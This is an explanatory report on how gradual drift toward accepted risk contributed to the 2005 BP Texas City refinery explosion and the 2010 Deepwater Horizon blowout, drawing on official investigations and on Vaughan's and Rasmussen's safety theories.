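# Drift toward accepted risk at BP Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon

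## What happened in the two accidents, and what does drift toward accepted risk mean?

Drift toward accepted risk is the gradual process by which an organisation comes to treat a departure from its own safety rules as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. Sociologists and safety engineers developed the idea mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, by studying the records of disasters to learn why experienced people had stopped worrying about something that later proved fatal. It matters most in industries where accidents are rare and very large, because a crew can break a rule for years before an accident shows why it was needed.

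Two accidents at operations of the British oil company BP seem to show drift toward accepted risk in detail. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 people. In both cases, official investigators found that people had worked around written instructions or explained away an odd instrument reading, and had thought little of it at the time.

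### Texas City, 2005

The Texas City accident began in the raffinate splitter, a distillation tower that separated raffinate, a blend of hydrocarbons partly used in petrol. The tower was a steel cylinder 170 feet tall that sorted the liquid by boiling point. When a furnace heated the raffinate, the lighter components turned to vapour and rose, while the heavier ones stayed liquid and ran down. Inside the tower, 70 trays made the rising vapour bubble through the falling liquid, and each tray sorted the mixture further. About 40 percent of the raffinate left the top as vapour, and the rest left the bottom as liquid.

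In steady operation, such a tower contains mostly vapour and froth, with a shallow pool of liquid at the bottom. A valve on the bottom outlet keeps the pool at a constant height by letting liquid out as fast as it comes in. The level transmitter, which measured the pool's height, covered only a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet of the tower. That range is enough as long as the pool stays at its normal height.

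A unit lacks this balance during a startup. Operators begin with a cold vessel, pump liquid into it, light the furnace burners by hand, and raise temperature, pressure and flow together until the automatic controls can take over. Liquid expands as it warms, and a valve left shut may do no harm at first but a great deal a few hours later. In 1996 Amoco, which owned the refinery until its merger with BP, reviewed 15 years of operating data and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during a startup than in normal running. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, estimates that they are five times more likely. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the main official account of the accident, gives both figures, which come from different data. BP's own guidelines recommended extra experienced staff for every startup.

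On the morning of 23 March a crew restarted the tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped liquid in for more than three hours while none came out, contrary to the written procedure. Starting with a higher level than the procedure allowed had become routine. The level transmitter, far out of its range, showed a level of about 8 feet and falling. Just before one o'clock the crew got liquid flowing out of the bottom, but this hot liquid heated the cold feed coming in, and the contents of the tower expanded faster. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid level was 158 feet.

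Ten minutes later it spilled over the top into a pipe that ran 148 feet down to three relief valves, which open when pressure climbs too high. The weight of the liquid in the pipe tripled the pressure at the valves, from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch. The valves opened and sent roughly 51,900 gallons toward a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such releases. The drum and its stack could hold 22,800 gallons. Liquid shot out of the open top of the stack, evaporated as it fell and spread as a flammable cloud. An idling diesel pickup about 25 feet from the drum probably ignited it. All 15 people killed were contract workers who had no part in the startup. They were in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which BP had put 121 feet from the drum.

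### The Macondo well, 2010

The oil and gas in a reservoir are already under pressure when drilling starts, and the crew has to hold them down until someone is ready to collect them. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, in *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, describes this as a balance of weights. The rock above the reservoir squeezes the oil and gas, and a drilled hole gives them a way up. Crews therefore fill the hole with drilling mud, a dense manufactured fluid, so that a column miles tall presses down at least as hard as the reservoir presses up. If the mud is too light, oil and gas push into the well. Drillers call this a kick, and an uncontrolled kick becomes a blowout. If the mud is too heavy, it cracks the surrounding rock and leaks away.

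At Macondo the range between mud that was too light and mud that was too heavy was narrow. On 9 April 2010 the mud cracked the rock near the bottom of the hole. The crew plugged the cracks, drilled cautiously to 18,360 feet and stopped there instead of at the planned 20,200, because BP's engineers concluded they had no margin left.

Mud is a temporary measure. To close a well for longer, crews line it with steel casing and pump cement down the inside. The cement flows out at the bottom, rises into the gap between the steel and the rock, and hardens there. This happens miles below the rig, so the crew has to judge from pressures and volumes at the surface whether the cement has gone where it should. The blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves that the crew can close in an emergency, sits on the seabed at the top of the well.

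On 20 April the crew was preparing for temporary abandonment, which means securing a drilled well so that the rig can leave and another can come back to the well later. Under BP's plan, the crew would replace thousands of feet of drilling mud, which weighed about 14.5 pounds per gallon, with seawater, which weighed 8.6. This would reduce the pressure at the bottom of the well by about 2,350 pounds per square inch. The crew would do most of this before setting a second cement plug higher up, so the cement at the bottom would have to hold by itself while the blowout preventer was open.

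The cement had not sealed the well. Early that evening, the only pressure test that could have exposed the leak gave abnormal readings, but the men in charge accepted it as a pass. At 8:02 p.m. the crew began replacing the remaining mud with seawater. Oil and gas entered the well as the weight of the mud came off, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) estimates that they flowed for almost an hour before anyone noticed.

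Gas expands as it rises. At Macondo it expanded more than a hundredfold between the seabed and the rig, so a modest leak far down can be violent by the time it reaches the rig. Soon after 9:40, mud burst onto the rig floor. The crew closed valves in the blowout preventer, but gas had already passed above it, and the first explosion followed at about 9:49. An emergency system that should have cut the drill pipe and sealed the well failed, and so did its automatic backup. Eleven people died. The other 115 aboard left the rig before it sank, 17 of them with serious injuries. About 4 million barrels of oil and gas escaped.

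### Who investigated

The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes, reviewed more than 30,000 documents on Texas City and conducted 370 interviews. In August 2005, during its investigation, it urged BP to commission an independent panel on the safety culture of its American refineries. James Baker, a former Secretary of State, chaired the panel, which reported in January 2007. The Baker Panel was not asked to examine the root causes of the explosion, so its findings concern BP's usual practices more than the events of 23 March. It examined five refineries and reported "toleration of serious deviations from safe operating practices" at each of them. BP also ran its own investigation, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, fined the company $21 million.

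The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reports that 25 of the Board's 26 recommendations after Texas City had been closed. The open one concerns management of change, the hazard review that a plant must carry out before it alters a procedure, a piece of equipment or an operating limit. The Board wants OSHA to require the same review for budget cuts, mergers and staff reductions. Such changes can loosen a company's safety practice even when no one edits a procedure.

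More bodies examined Macondo. The president set up the National Commission, whose Chief Counsel led the technical inquiry and published a separate report. The Coast Guard and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management formed a Joint Investigation Team, and the National Academy of Engineering did its own study. BP and Transocean, the contractor that owned the rig and employed its drilling crew, each published an account. The Chemical Safety Board joined in July 2010, after members of Congress asked it to apply what it had learned at Texas City. It did not publish the last volumes of its report until 2016, partly because it had to take Transocean to court for documents.

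These reports do not carry equal weight. BP and Transocean wrote theirs while facing enormous claims for damages. Most of the others appeared before engineers had finished testing the blowout preventer, and before some rig workers who had earlier invoked their right to silence testified at a trial in 2016. The men who made the last decisions on the rig floor died there, and the National Commission accepted that it would never know why they acted as they did. Any claim that drift explains their conduct is therefore an inference from survivors' accounts and instrument records.

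### Drift toward accepted risk

The best-known name for the process, normalization of deviance, comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The accident happened because O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets, failed. Vaughan had been looking for a case of organisational misconduct, and the official report seemed to describe one, in which managers gambled under pressure to launch. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that she changed her mind after reading documents in the National Archives, which showed that NASA had a clear procedure for deciding whether to fly and followed it consistently.

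The failure happened within the official procedure. Engineers could not observe the seals in flight, so they examined them after the shuttle returned, worked out what had caused any damage, applied a fix such as heat-resistant putty, and cleared the next flight. Each sign of danger led to an official acknowledgement, a review of the evidence, a formal decision to accept the risk, and another launch. Each safe return made the damage look more tolerable, and each exception became the standard for judging the next. On the eve of the final launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer warned against flying below 53°F, but they lacked the data to persuade managers who had seen the seals survive before. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. According to a passage of the book that appears in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, engineers and managers had together arrived at a view of things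 "that allowed them to carry on as if nothing was wrong".

Challenger fits the phrase "departure from its own safety rules" only loosely. NASA's paperwork was in order, but its engineers had changed their idea of how a healthy seal should look. At Texas City the crew departed from a written startup procedure, which is a clearer deviation and easier to find afterwards.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a more general explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictures any job as a space in which workers have some freedom to choose how and when they act. The space is bounded by economic failure, a workload that people will not bear, and the limit beyond which the work stops being safe. Managers push activity away from economic failure by asking for efficiency, and workers reduce their workload by looking for easier ways to do the job. Everyone also tries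 small variations, which Rasmussen compares to Brownian motion, the random jitter of particles in a fluid. Under these two pressures, the variations drift toward the limit of safety. Safety campaigns counter the drift by creating a perceived limit some way short of the real one, which leaves a margin for error. A crew that crosses the perceived limit usually comes to no harm, because the margin absorbs the error, and so it concludes that the limit was too cautious.

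Rasmussen also gives a reason why nobody stops the drift. Hazardous plants have several defences, and each decision-maker sees only a few of them. In his diagram of the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987, extra equipment, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, a tight schedule and a change of port all trace back to different people, each of whom was saving money or time in a way that seemed sensible. He cites court reports on that accident and on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl as evidence of "a systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident" rather than a coincidence of independent errors. But every one of these cases ended in disaster, so they don't show how many organisations moved the same way and then corrected themselves or avoided an accident by luck.

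He also observes that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants who want to disrupt their office do it by working exactly to rule. This complicates any search for drift, because after an accident an investigator will always find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice. The broken rule by itself proves little, so the investigator needs to know whether practice was changing, in which direction, and how much margin it had used up.

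Scott Snook, an organisational theorist, described a version of drift that needs neither an official review nor pressure from above. In his 2000 study of how American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, he called it practical drift, "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". A procedure doesn't cover some local circumstance, workers find a workaround that succeeds, and with repetition the workaround becomes accepted. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board makes a related distinction for Macondo between work as imagined, the task as its planners describe it, and work as done, the task as the crew carries it out.

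Unlike a single mistake, drift develops over time, and Texas City had both. The control board operator shut the tower's outlet valve partly because of a confusing instruction about which storage tanks were full. That was a mistake made that morning, and it would have surprised his colleagues. They would not have been surprised that a level reading of 97 percent didn't worry him. The procedure called for 50 percent, but he could not recall a startup with a level that low.

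Drift differs from sabotage in that the people involved generally want the job to go well. BP's two representatives on the rig said that the harmless explanation for the strange pressure readings came from Jason Anderson, a supervisor who died in the accident. Ordinary wrongdoing is harder to separate from drift. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan concluded that NASA had made a disastrous mistake but had committed no misconduct. Under American safety law, however, a violation can be "willful" without any intent to disregard the law's requirements if it shows "plain indifference" to them. OSHA found 301 willful violations at Texas City. An organisation can reach plain indifference through small steps that each seemed reasonable, so conduct that a sociologist would call drift may be an offence to a regulator.

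Drift does not explain a bad original design, which is dangerous from the first day. The blowdown drum at Texas City dated from the 1950s and vented to the open air, with no flare to burn off what came out. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that in 1997 Amoco replaced the drum with similar equipment, although its own standards called for something safer, such as a flare, when it made a major modification. Eight serious releases from the stack in the years before the explosion led to no investigation. These later decisions to accept the flaw look much more like drift.

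An automated operator, a system that runs or directs plant operations in place of a person, could rely first on written instructions and follow them where a crew would not. Which of the habits behind these two accidents would it have avoided, which would it have learned from the people and records around it, and which would it have failed to detect?

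## How did overfilling the tower become the normal way to start it?

By the spring of 2005, operators at Texas City had been overfilling the raffinate splitter during startups for at least five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined five years of startup data from the refinery's control computer and found that the crew on 23 March, the day of the explosion, had departed from the procedure in much the same ways as the crews before it. BP's own investigators, however, concluded in May that failures by personnel before and during the startup had led to the explosion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP blames personnel mistakes for refinery explosion* (2005).

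### Nineteen startups

The written procedure called for operators to fill the bottom of the tower until the level transmitter read 50 percent, or about 6.5 feet of liquid, and then switch the tower's outlet valve to automatic to hold the level there. Separate alarms sounded if the reading rose above 72 percent or fell below 35 percent. A pressure alarm sounded at 32 pounds per square inch.

Between April 2000 and 23 March 2005, operators started the tower 19 times. In 15 of these startups the liquid rose above the top of the transmitter's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The level passed the high alarm point 65 times in all, and the tower ran for more than 50 hours with that alarm on. The pressure passed its alarm limit in 14 startups. Operators kept the level within the transmitter's range and the pressure within its limit throughout only one startup.

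The 19 include the day of the accident, so the level went off the scale in at least 14 of the 18 earlier startups. In its preliminary findings, the Board (CSB, 2005) had made a rougher count and reported excess liquid in 13 of 16 earlier startups. By either count, the level went too high in about four out of five startups.

The operators were deliberately keeping the level high, as they told the Board in interviews. The level did move violently, and an average startup had three large swings in the level and in the flow of liquid out of the tower. But if the operators had only been struggling to control it, the level would have gone too low about as often as too high, and the low alarm came on only nine times, for a little over five hours in total.

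They also heated the tower faster than the procedure allowed. It limited the liquid returning from the furnace to 275°F and the heating rate to 50°F an hour, because faster heating could drive the pressure too high. In most of the 19 startups, they went above 275°F and heated at more than 100°F an hour. In six, they heated at more than 150°F an hour.

### Why operators aimed high

The operators were worried about the furnace. A pump drew heavy raffinate from the bottom of the tower and sent it through the furnace and back to heat the tower. If the level in the tower fell too far, the pump would run out of liquid, the flow through the furnace tubes would stop, and the burners could damage the tubes. An automatic trip protected the tubes by cutting off the fuel when the flow fell too low, but this also halted the startup.

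Operators expected the level to drop when the pumps started and liquid from the tower filled the equipment around it, and then to swing up and down. They told the Board that if they kept the level at 50 percent, a drop could cut off the flow to the furnace. So they filled the tower until the transmitter read close to 100 percent or went off its scale. They also often left the outlet valve in manual, which holds it at the opening the operator chooses, until the swings died down.

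A crew that let the level drop could lose its startup, but a crew that overfilled the tower by several feet would usually see nothing happen except an alarm it already expected, because no automatic device cut the feed or the furnace when the level was high. Over several years this would have taught operators to fear a low level and ignore a high one, and the Board concluded that they knew the risks of the first but not the second.

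BP did little to correct this. Its two-day troubleshooting course for board operators, who run the units from a control room, did not cover what happens when a tower overfills. Most of their other training was on the job, and trainees went through a startup only if one took place during their shifts. Operators learned to start the tower largely from more experienced colleagues, who filled it high.

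The procedure did not explain why 50 percent mattered either. At the CSB's *BP American Refinery Explosion Public Meeting* (2007), the investigator Cheryl MacKenzie said that it failed to describe the serious safety consequences of losing control of the level. An operator would have been weighing an unexplained number against a danger he knew from experience.

The psychologist James Reason calls departures from procedure like these "necessary violations", because workers have to make them to get the job done. The Board takes the term from a book by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins and applies it to Texas City. The procedure did not mention the swings, which happened in most startups and could wreck the furnace, so the operators had to find their own way of coping with them.

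The term fits only part of what they did. Concern for the furnace is a reason to start above 50 percent, perhaps at 80 or 90, but a much weaker reason to go past 100, because from there the operator could no longer tell whether the tower held 10 feet of liquid or 100. The operators' account rests on their own experience, and the Board does not report a trial in which a crew held the level at 50 percent to see whether the furnace would trip. They may have been right that the written figure was unworkable, but nobody had checked, although BP's management-of-change rules provided a way to do so.

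### How the procedure lost its authority

Managers let operators and supervisors add, edit and remove steps in the startup procedure without a management of change review, which would have required someone to ask what could go wrong if the liquid level in the tower was high. An operator could also write "N/A", for "not applicable", beside any step and use another method. The procedure began by describing its contents as a guide, although OSHA's rules for hazardous processes treat such procedures as required instructions.

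The startup procedure was also out of date, because engineers had changed how the unit ran and nobody had revised the steps to match. Managers at Texas City still certified the procedures every year as complete and up to date. The Board concluded that operators had learned to treat them as outdated guidance. An operator who had found one step to be wrong had fair reason to doubt the others, including the correct ones.

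One of the changes that never reached the procedure made the old habits more dangerous. The tower's relief valves originally opened at 70 pounds per square inch or slightly more. In 2003, because of corrosion, BP lowered the maximum pressure allowed in the tower and reset the valves to open at 40, 41 and 42. Pressure had long run high during startups. According to a 1995 report on a release during a startup, it "easily raises to 45-50 psig" (pounds per square inch), at least three times the normal figure. That was well below the pressure that opened the valves in 1995, but after 2003 it would open them and send hydrocarbons to the blowdown drum, even if the crew started the tower as it always had.

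Crews also kept using a workaround after the investigation of the 1995 release. A crew had been venting the tower through an 8-inch valve that operators worked from the ground with a chain. One operator opened the valve fully when he thought he was closing it, and flammable vapour poured from the blowdown stack for over 20 hours. The investigators wanted the company to revise the procedure so that crews would have little or no need for the chain valve. Instead, Amoco marked "open" and "closed" where the chain came through the deck. The labels made the valve easier to use correctly, and crews kept venting the tower through it in most startups in the five years before the explosion.

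### Why nobody looked into the earlier startups

BP investigated none of the 18 startups before 23 March. Managers could have looked at the data at any time, but engineers and supervisors told the Board they did not know about the deviations.

BP's operating envelope programme set limits for pressures, levels and flows, and a computer recorded how often and for how long a unit went outside them. A serious breach was supposed to lead to an incident report, and repeated breaches to a management of change review. But nobody had ever switched on the feature that sent reports of breaches to operations managers. Even if it had been on, it would not have caught the high levels, because BP had set no upper limit for the level in this tower. BP's documents still gave the tower's pressure limit as 70 pounds per square inch, the figure from before 2003. Meanwhile, refinery managers had described the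 programme to senior BP managers as an important way to control operating risks.

A separate rule required any event that opened the relief valves to the blowdown drum to be entered in BP's incident database. In two startups since the beginning of 2003, the pressure had gone above the valves' new settings and the valves had probably opened, but neither startup led to an investigation.

The refinery already had good reason to worry about high levels. In February 1994 another distillation tower in the same unit, 115 feet tall, filled with liquid because of an undiagnosed blockage at the bottom. Operators struggled for 24 hours to bring the level down while its transmitter stayed at 91 percent. The relief valves finally opened, and a large cloud of vapour left the blowdown stack. Amoco investigated this release and another that followed five days later, and drew up nine actions. It never completed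 four of them, and neither Amoco nor BP went on to set a high-level limit for any of the unit's three distillation towers.

The Board regards the earlier high startups of the raffinate splitter as near misses, events that could have become accidents if circumstances had been slightly different. It made this judgement after the accident, and in none of those startups did the liquid rise as high as it did on 23 March. An engineer looking through the data in 2004 would have seen untidy startups that all ended safely, but also that operators often did not know how much liquid was in the tower. That was a good enough reason to investigate, even if no accident had followed.

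### The night of 22–23 March 2005

BP supervisors decided to begin the startup during the night shift. The night lead operator filled the tower from a satellite control room near the equipment, while the night board operator ran two other units from the central control room. The lead operator did not use the written procedure or record the steps he had completed.

Feed began flowing to the tower at 2:15 a.m. At 3:09 the level transmitter's reading passed 72 percent and the high level alarm sounded. A second alarm, independent of the transmitter, should have sounded at about 78 percent but did not work. The lead operator stopped filling the tower when the transmitter read 99 percent, which should have meant 8.95 feet of liquid. The Board later calculated that the tower held 13.3 feet.

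This was an ordinary filling by the standards of the previous five years. Unusually, the crew then stopped the startup, with the pumps off and the outlet valve closed, and left the rest for the day shift. The procedure described one continuous startup and had no instructions for a second crew taking over a half-finished one.

Shortly before 5:00 a.m., about an hour before his shift ended, the lead operator went home. He briefly told his supervisor and the night board operator what he had done. The entry in the central control room's logbook read, "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." In refinery jargon, packing equipment means filling it with product. The day board operator arrived at 6:06 and talked to the night board operator, who left at 6:23. The night board operator had not done the filling, so he could tell his replacement little beyond what was in the logbook.

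From this entry, the day board operator understood that only the tower contained liquid. On 23 March, however, the heat exchangers and piping were also full, because the lead operator had filled them. Operators overfilled the tower partly to allow for the liquid that would leave it to fill this equipment. An operator who believed the equipment was empty therefore had good reason to expect the tower level to fall when the pumps started.

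The Board attributed the poor handover to BP, which had no policy on how shifts should communicate and did not enforce formal handovers. Operators at Texas City were still using blank lined notebooks, which another BP refinery, at Grangemouth in Scotland, had already replaced. A study there in the early 1990s found that some operators wrote at length and others hardly at all, with no guidance on what the next shift needed to know. The refinery then introduced logbooks with required headings, such as safety, maintenance problems and outstanding work. Operators began recording more about technical problems, and the logs became easier to read.

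### The morning

The day supervisor who knew the unit, whom the Board calls Supervisor A, arrived at 7:15, more than an hour late, and spoke to nobody from the night shift. Shift directors had met early that morning and understood that the startup would not go ahead, because the raffinate storage tanks seemed to be full. They told the other day supervisor, who had no experience of the unit, but the message never reached the operators. Supervisor A told the operators to start without handing out the procedure or going through it with them, although the procedure itself required this. No manager above the frontline supervisors has acknowledged authorising the startup.

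The operators then misunderstood each other about the tanks. The day shift's lead operator gave the board operator instructions by telephone and radio, in an exchange the Board calls rushed and vague. The lead operator believed he had said that the tanks for light raffinate, the part that leaves the top of the tower, were full, and that it should go into the heavy raffinate line. The board operator believed he had heard that heavy raffinate, the liquid in the bottom of the tower, must not go to storage. So the outside operators rearranged the valves for light raffinate, while the board operator kept the heavy raffinate outlet valve closed. Nobody had written the instruction down, so neither side could check it. The storage area's log from the night before recorded that a heavy raffinate tank was filling up, so what the board operator thought he had heard would not have seemed strange to him.

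He was also used to holding back liquid in the tower. His six years at the control board included four startups in the previous five years. He was keeping the outlet in manual to protect the equipment downstream, as operators often did, and the instruction gave him a further reason. An instruction to leave the valve shut might have alarmed an operator who was used to setting it on automatic at 50 percent.

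At 9:40 he opened the valve for three minutes. Feed began flowing at 9:51, when the transmitter read 97 percent, and the crew lit two furnace burners four minutes later. For the next three hours, about 20,000 barrels a day went into the tower and little or nothing came out. A faulty flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving, and nobody worked out how much liquid was building up.

| Time | What the crew did | Transmitter reading | Level it implied | Actual level |
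|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3:30 a.m. | Finished the night filling | 99% | 8.95 feet | 13.3 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | Lit two more burners | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | Increased fuel to the furnace | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | Cut fuel and began to open the outlet | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | Had liquid flowing out faster than it came in | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

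The board operator followed his own rule instead of the written 50 percent, believing he was safe as long as he kept the level within the transmitter's range. He could not detect overfilling this way, although the rule looks sensible. Because technicians had set the transmitter for a denser liquid, its reading fell as the raffinate warmed. Once liquid covered the instrument, the reading would stay below 100 percent and keep falling, no matter how full the tower became.

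The falling reading also matched his experience. He thought it normal for the level to drop as a tower heated up, and the silence of the second alarm seemed to confirm that it had. He might have been puzzled if the transmitter had stuck at 97 percent, but its false, falling reading looked like the beginning of a normal startup.

Other things made it harder for him to notice. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five to six hours a night. He was responsible for three units, which BP estimated took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even when running steadily. Supervisor A left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and nobody with experience of the unit replaced him, contrary to BP's startup guidelines. The Board thinks fatigue probably contributed to the accident, because tired people tend to fix on one symptom and lose sight of its cause. Fatigue may help explain why three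 hours passed before anyone acted, but it does much less to explain the high filling, which operators did on purpose and for reasons they could state.

At 12:41 the pressure in the tower reached 33 pounds per square inch because the rising liquid was squeezing the nitrogen left inside. The crew thought the bottom of the tower had overheated, as it often had in earlier startups. They had been heating the tower at 73°F an hour, above the permitted 50, but crews had heated faster than that in most earlier startups, so the rate would not have struck them as dangerous. To deal with the supposed overheating, they vented the tower through the chain valve and reduced the fuel, and the pressure came down.

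At about the same time, the board operator became concerned that no heavy raffinate was leaving the tower and discussed it with the lead operator. Starting at 12:42, he opened the outlet in steps, but liquid did not start to flow until 12:59. By then the tower was nearly full, and the hot outflow set off the expansion that carried liquid over the top. At 1:11 Supervisor A discussed the startup with the lead operator by telephone and suggested opening a bypass valve to relieve the pressure. Neither man raised the possibility that the tower was too full.

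When the pressure shot up at 1:14, the crew again suspected trapped gas, or else a shortage of reflux, the condensed liquid that a pump returns to the top of the tower. The high-level alarm on the blowdown drum had not sounded, which made an overflow seem less likely. The board operator reduced the fuel to the furnace and fully opened the tower's outlet. At 1:17 other operators started the reflux pump, which sent more liquid into the top of a tower that was already overflowing. The furnace fuel was not completely off until 1:19:59, five seconds before the explosion, and nobody had stopped the feed.

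## Why were silent alarms and unfinished checks accepted?

Crews at both sites worked with alarms that could not warn them, some for years, and in most cases somebody knew. The alarms failed in three ways. A broken alarm has a fault, which the crew may not have noticed. A bypassed alarm is one whose sound or automatic action someone has deliberately turned off. An alarm that is always on works as designed, but the crew has stopped paying attention to it. Texas City had several broken instruments and one alarm that crews expected to hear in every startup. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew had bypassed some of the gas protection.

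### Broken instruments at Texas City

The raffinate splitter had a second high-level alarm, independent of the level transmitter, set to sound at about 78 percent. It did not sound when the night crew filled the tower past that level. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, nobody noticed the failure, so nobody wrote a work order or mentioned it in the logbook.

The operators had little chance of noticing that the second alarm had failed, because they did not know its set-point, which was missing from the startup procedure, the control system's data and the training materials. The board operator took the alarm's silence as confirmation that the level was falling. But the transmitter's reading started at 97 percent and did not fall to 78 until 1:04 p.m., so even if every reading had been correct, the alarm should have been on for the previous three hours. An operator who knew the set-point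 would have seen that the two instruments disagreed and had reason to distrust both.

The transmitter gave wrong readings because it was calibrated for a liquid with a specific gravity of 0.8, or 80 percent of the density of water. Raffinate is less dense than that, and heat lowers its density further. This kind of transmitter measures the force the liquid exerts and converts it into a height by assuming a density. While the surface is within the instrument's 5-foot span, a wrong density gives a wrong height, but the reading still rises with the liquid. Once liquid covers the whole span, only a change in density can move the reading. From then on, the reading fell as the raffinate got hotter, which reassured the board operator.

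During the maintenance shutdown, operators had reported that the transmitter was inaccurate. They had also reported a problem with the sight glass, a window for viewing the liquid from beside the tower. Mechanics could not repair either one while the unit was running, because the valves that isolated them from the tower leaked. Workers installed new valves after a revised work order added them to the maintenance list on 10 March. BP's supervisors then decided that too little time was left to repair the transmitter and postponed the repair until after the startup.

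The new valves may have made delaying the repair look harmless, since mechanics could now isolate the transmitter with the unit running. A doubtful level reading might be only a nuisance during a few weeks of steady operation, but during a startup it was the crew's main evidence of how much liquid the tower held. The supervisors had therefore scheduled the repair for just after the crew would need the reading most.

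The sight glass had been useless for several years because a dark residue coated the inside. The board operator knew this and did not ask anyone outside to check the level. The Board concluded that he "truly had no functional and accurate measure of tower level". Each fault was probably easier to accept because the other instruments seemed to make up for it. A dirty sight glass matters less if the transmitter works, as does a doubtful transmitter if there is a separate alarm. Nobody had considered the faults together to see which instruments the crew could still rely on.

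The control screens made it harder to see that the tower was filling, because one showed how much raffinate was entering the unit, another showed how much was leaving, and the system did not calculate the difference. Even with the faulty flow meter, the two figures side by side would have shown the tower gaining roughly 2,000 barrels over three hours. The British safety regulator had already found a similar weakness after explosions at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994, and recommended that control systems give operators an overview of the whole process, with a summary of flows in and out where appropriate.

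### Checks that people signed for but did not do

Steps in the startup procedure should have exposed several of these faults. On 26 February and 22 March, operators at the control board tried to move a valve that vents gas from the tower during startup, and colleagues outside saw that it did not move. They reported it to a frontline supervisor. Nobody wrote a work order, and the same supervisor later signed the step confirming that all the control valves worked.

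Also on 22 March, a supervisor stopped instrument technicians who had tested only some of the critical alarms, saying that the startup was beginning and there was no time to test the rest. The supervisor still initialled the step as complete. A proper test of the second high-level alarm would probably have shown that it was not working, about a day before the board operator relied on it.

The procedure also required confirmation that the unit had adequate staff and that someone had corrected any unsafe conditions. A trainee initialled both steps on his supervisor's instructions. He later acknowledged that, on his trainer's orders, he had signed for numerous tasks without knowing whether anyone had done them. Even an honest signature for staffing would have meant little, because the procedure did not define "adequate".

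The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found a "check the box" mentality across the refinery, where people completed safety paperwork even when they had not met the requirements. Habit is therefore a better explanation for these shortcuts than one crew's haste alone. The habit also hid its own effects, because people who saw a signature on the form had less reason to ask about the valve or the alarms than if the line had been blank.

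The refinery did no part of a larger check, the pre-startup safety review, because the area's process safety coordinator did not know that the review was required for this unit. For two years, BP had required one whenever a unit came back from major maintenance. A technical team led by the operations superintendent was supposed to verify the instruments, alarms, procedures and training, and to confirm that people not needed for the startup had left the unit and neighbouring units. Senior managers, including the refinery's process safety manager, then had to sign before the startup could go ahead.

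The written policy was still marked "For Comment", and BP formally adopted it only after the accident. The coordinator's mistake therefore looks more like ignorance of a fairly new rule than a gradual loss of respect for an old one. It was also the most serious omission. A genuine review could have led managers to delay the startup until the instruments worked, or to move the contractors out of the trailers where they died. If managers had treated the review as another form to sign, it would have achieved neither, but it would still have put the decision before people outside the crew.

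### Alarms that were always on, and one that nobody switched on

The first high-level alarm worked properly and stayed on from the night filling until the explosion ten hours later. The board operator remembered that someone had acknowledged it before he came on shift. It did not worry him because crews expected to hear it. New equipment would have made no difference, because the alarm would have come on in any startup that followed the crews' usual practice.

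Other alarms went off too late to help. At 1:16 p.m., after the relief valves had opened, the control system recorded a high-level alarm in a box on the sewer line that drained the blowdown drum, then three more in the sewers over the next two minutes. These alarms indicated that liquid was pouring out of the unit, but the alarm on the blowdown drum did not sound until the moment of the explosion. Shortly before the explosion, a radio message told the crew that the drum was overflowing. The operators said they had no time to sound the emergency alarm.

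The operating envelope programme could have warned managers of breaches for years before the accident, but nobody had switched on its reports. The reports would have contained very little about this tower anyway, because BP's limits for it were missing or outdated. On 23 March the pressure reached about 63 pounds per square inch, enough to open all three relief valves, but the programme would not have counted that as a breach. Managers would have had to correct the limits as well as turn on the reports, and without reports they had little reason to look at the limits.

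### Bypassed protection on the Deepwater Horizon

The rig had gas detectors where gas might collect, such as the drill floor and the air intakes for the engine rooms. They sent signals to a panel on the bridge, with copies at the driller's station and in the engine control room. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified about these systems to the Joint Investigation Team on 23 July 2010. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) relies on his sworn testimony for its two main findings about bypassed protection.

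According to Williams, it was standard practice to set a number of detectors to "inhibited", which meant that they still reported gas to the control panel but sounded no alarm. This kept false alarms from waking people. *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* (Hilzenrath, 2010), published in the Washington Post, reports that Williams told his supervisors about the setting and that they answered that orders were to keep it that way. On this account, the supervisors knew about the practice and someone with authority had approved it.

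The other finding was that the crew had bypassed an automatic shutdown on the blowout preventer's control panel in the drill shack, a cabin on the drill floor. Clean air kept the pressure inside the panel higher than outside, so that gas could not reach its electrical parts. If the pressure dropped, the panel was supposed to cut its own power, and someone then had to clear the fault and restart it. The crew had bypassed the shutdown because opening the panel's doors could trigger it. A crew member had told Williams that the panel had "been in bypass for five years" and that crews across the company's fleet did the same.

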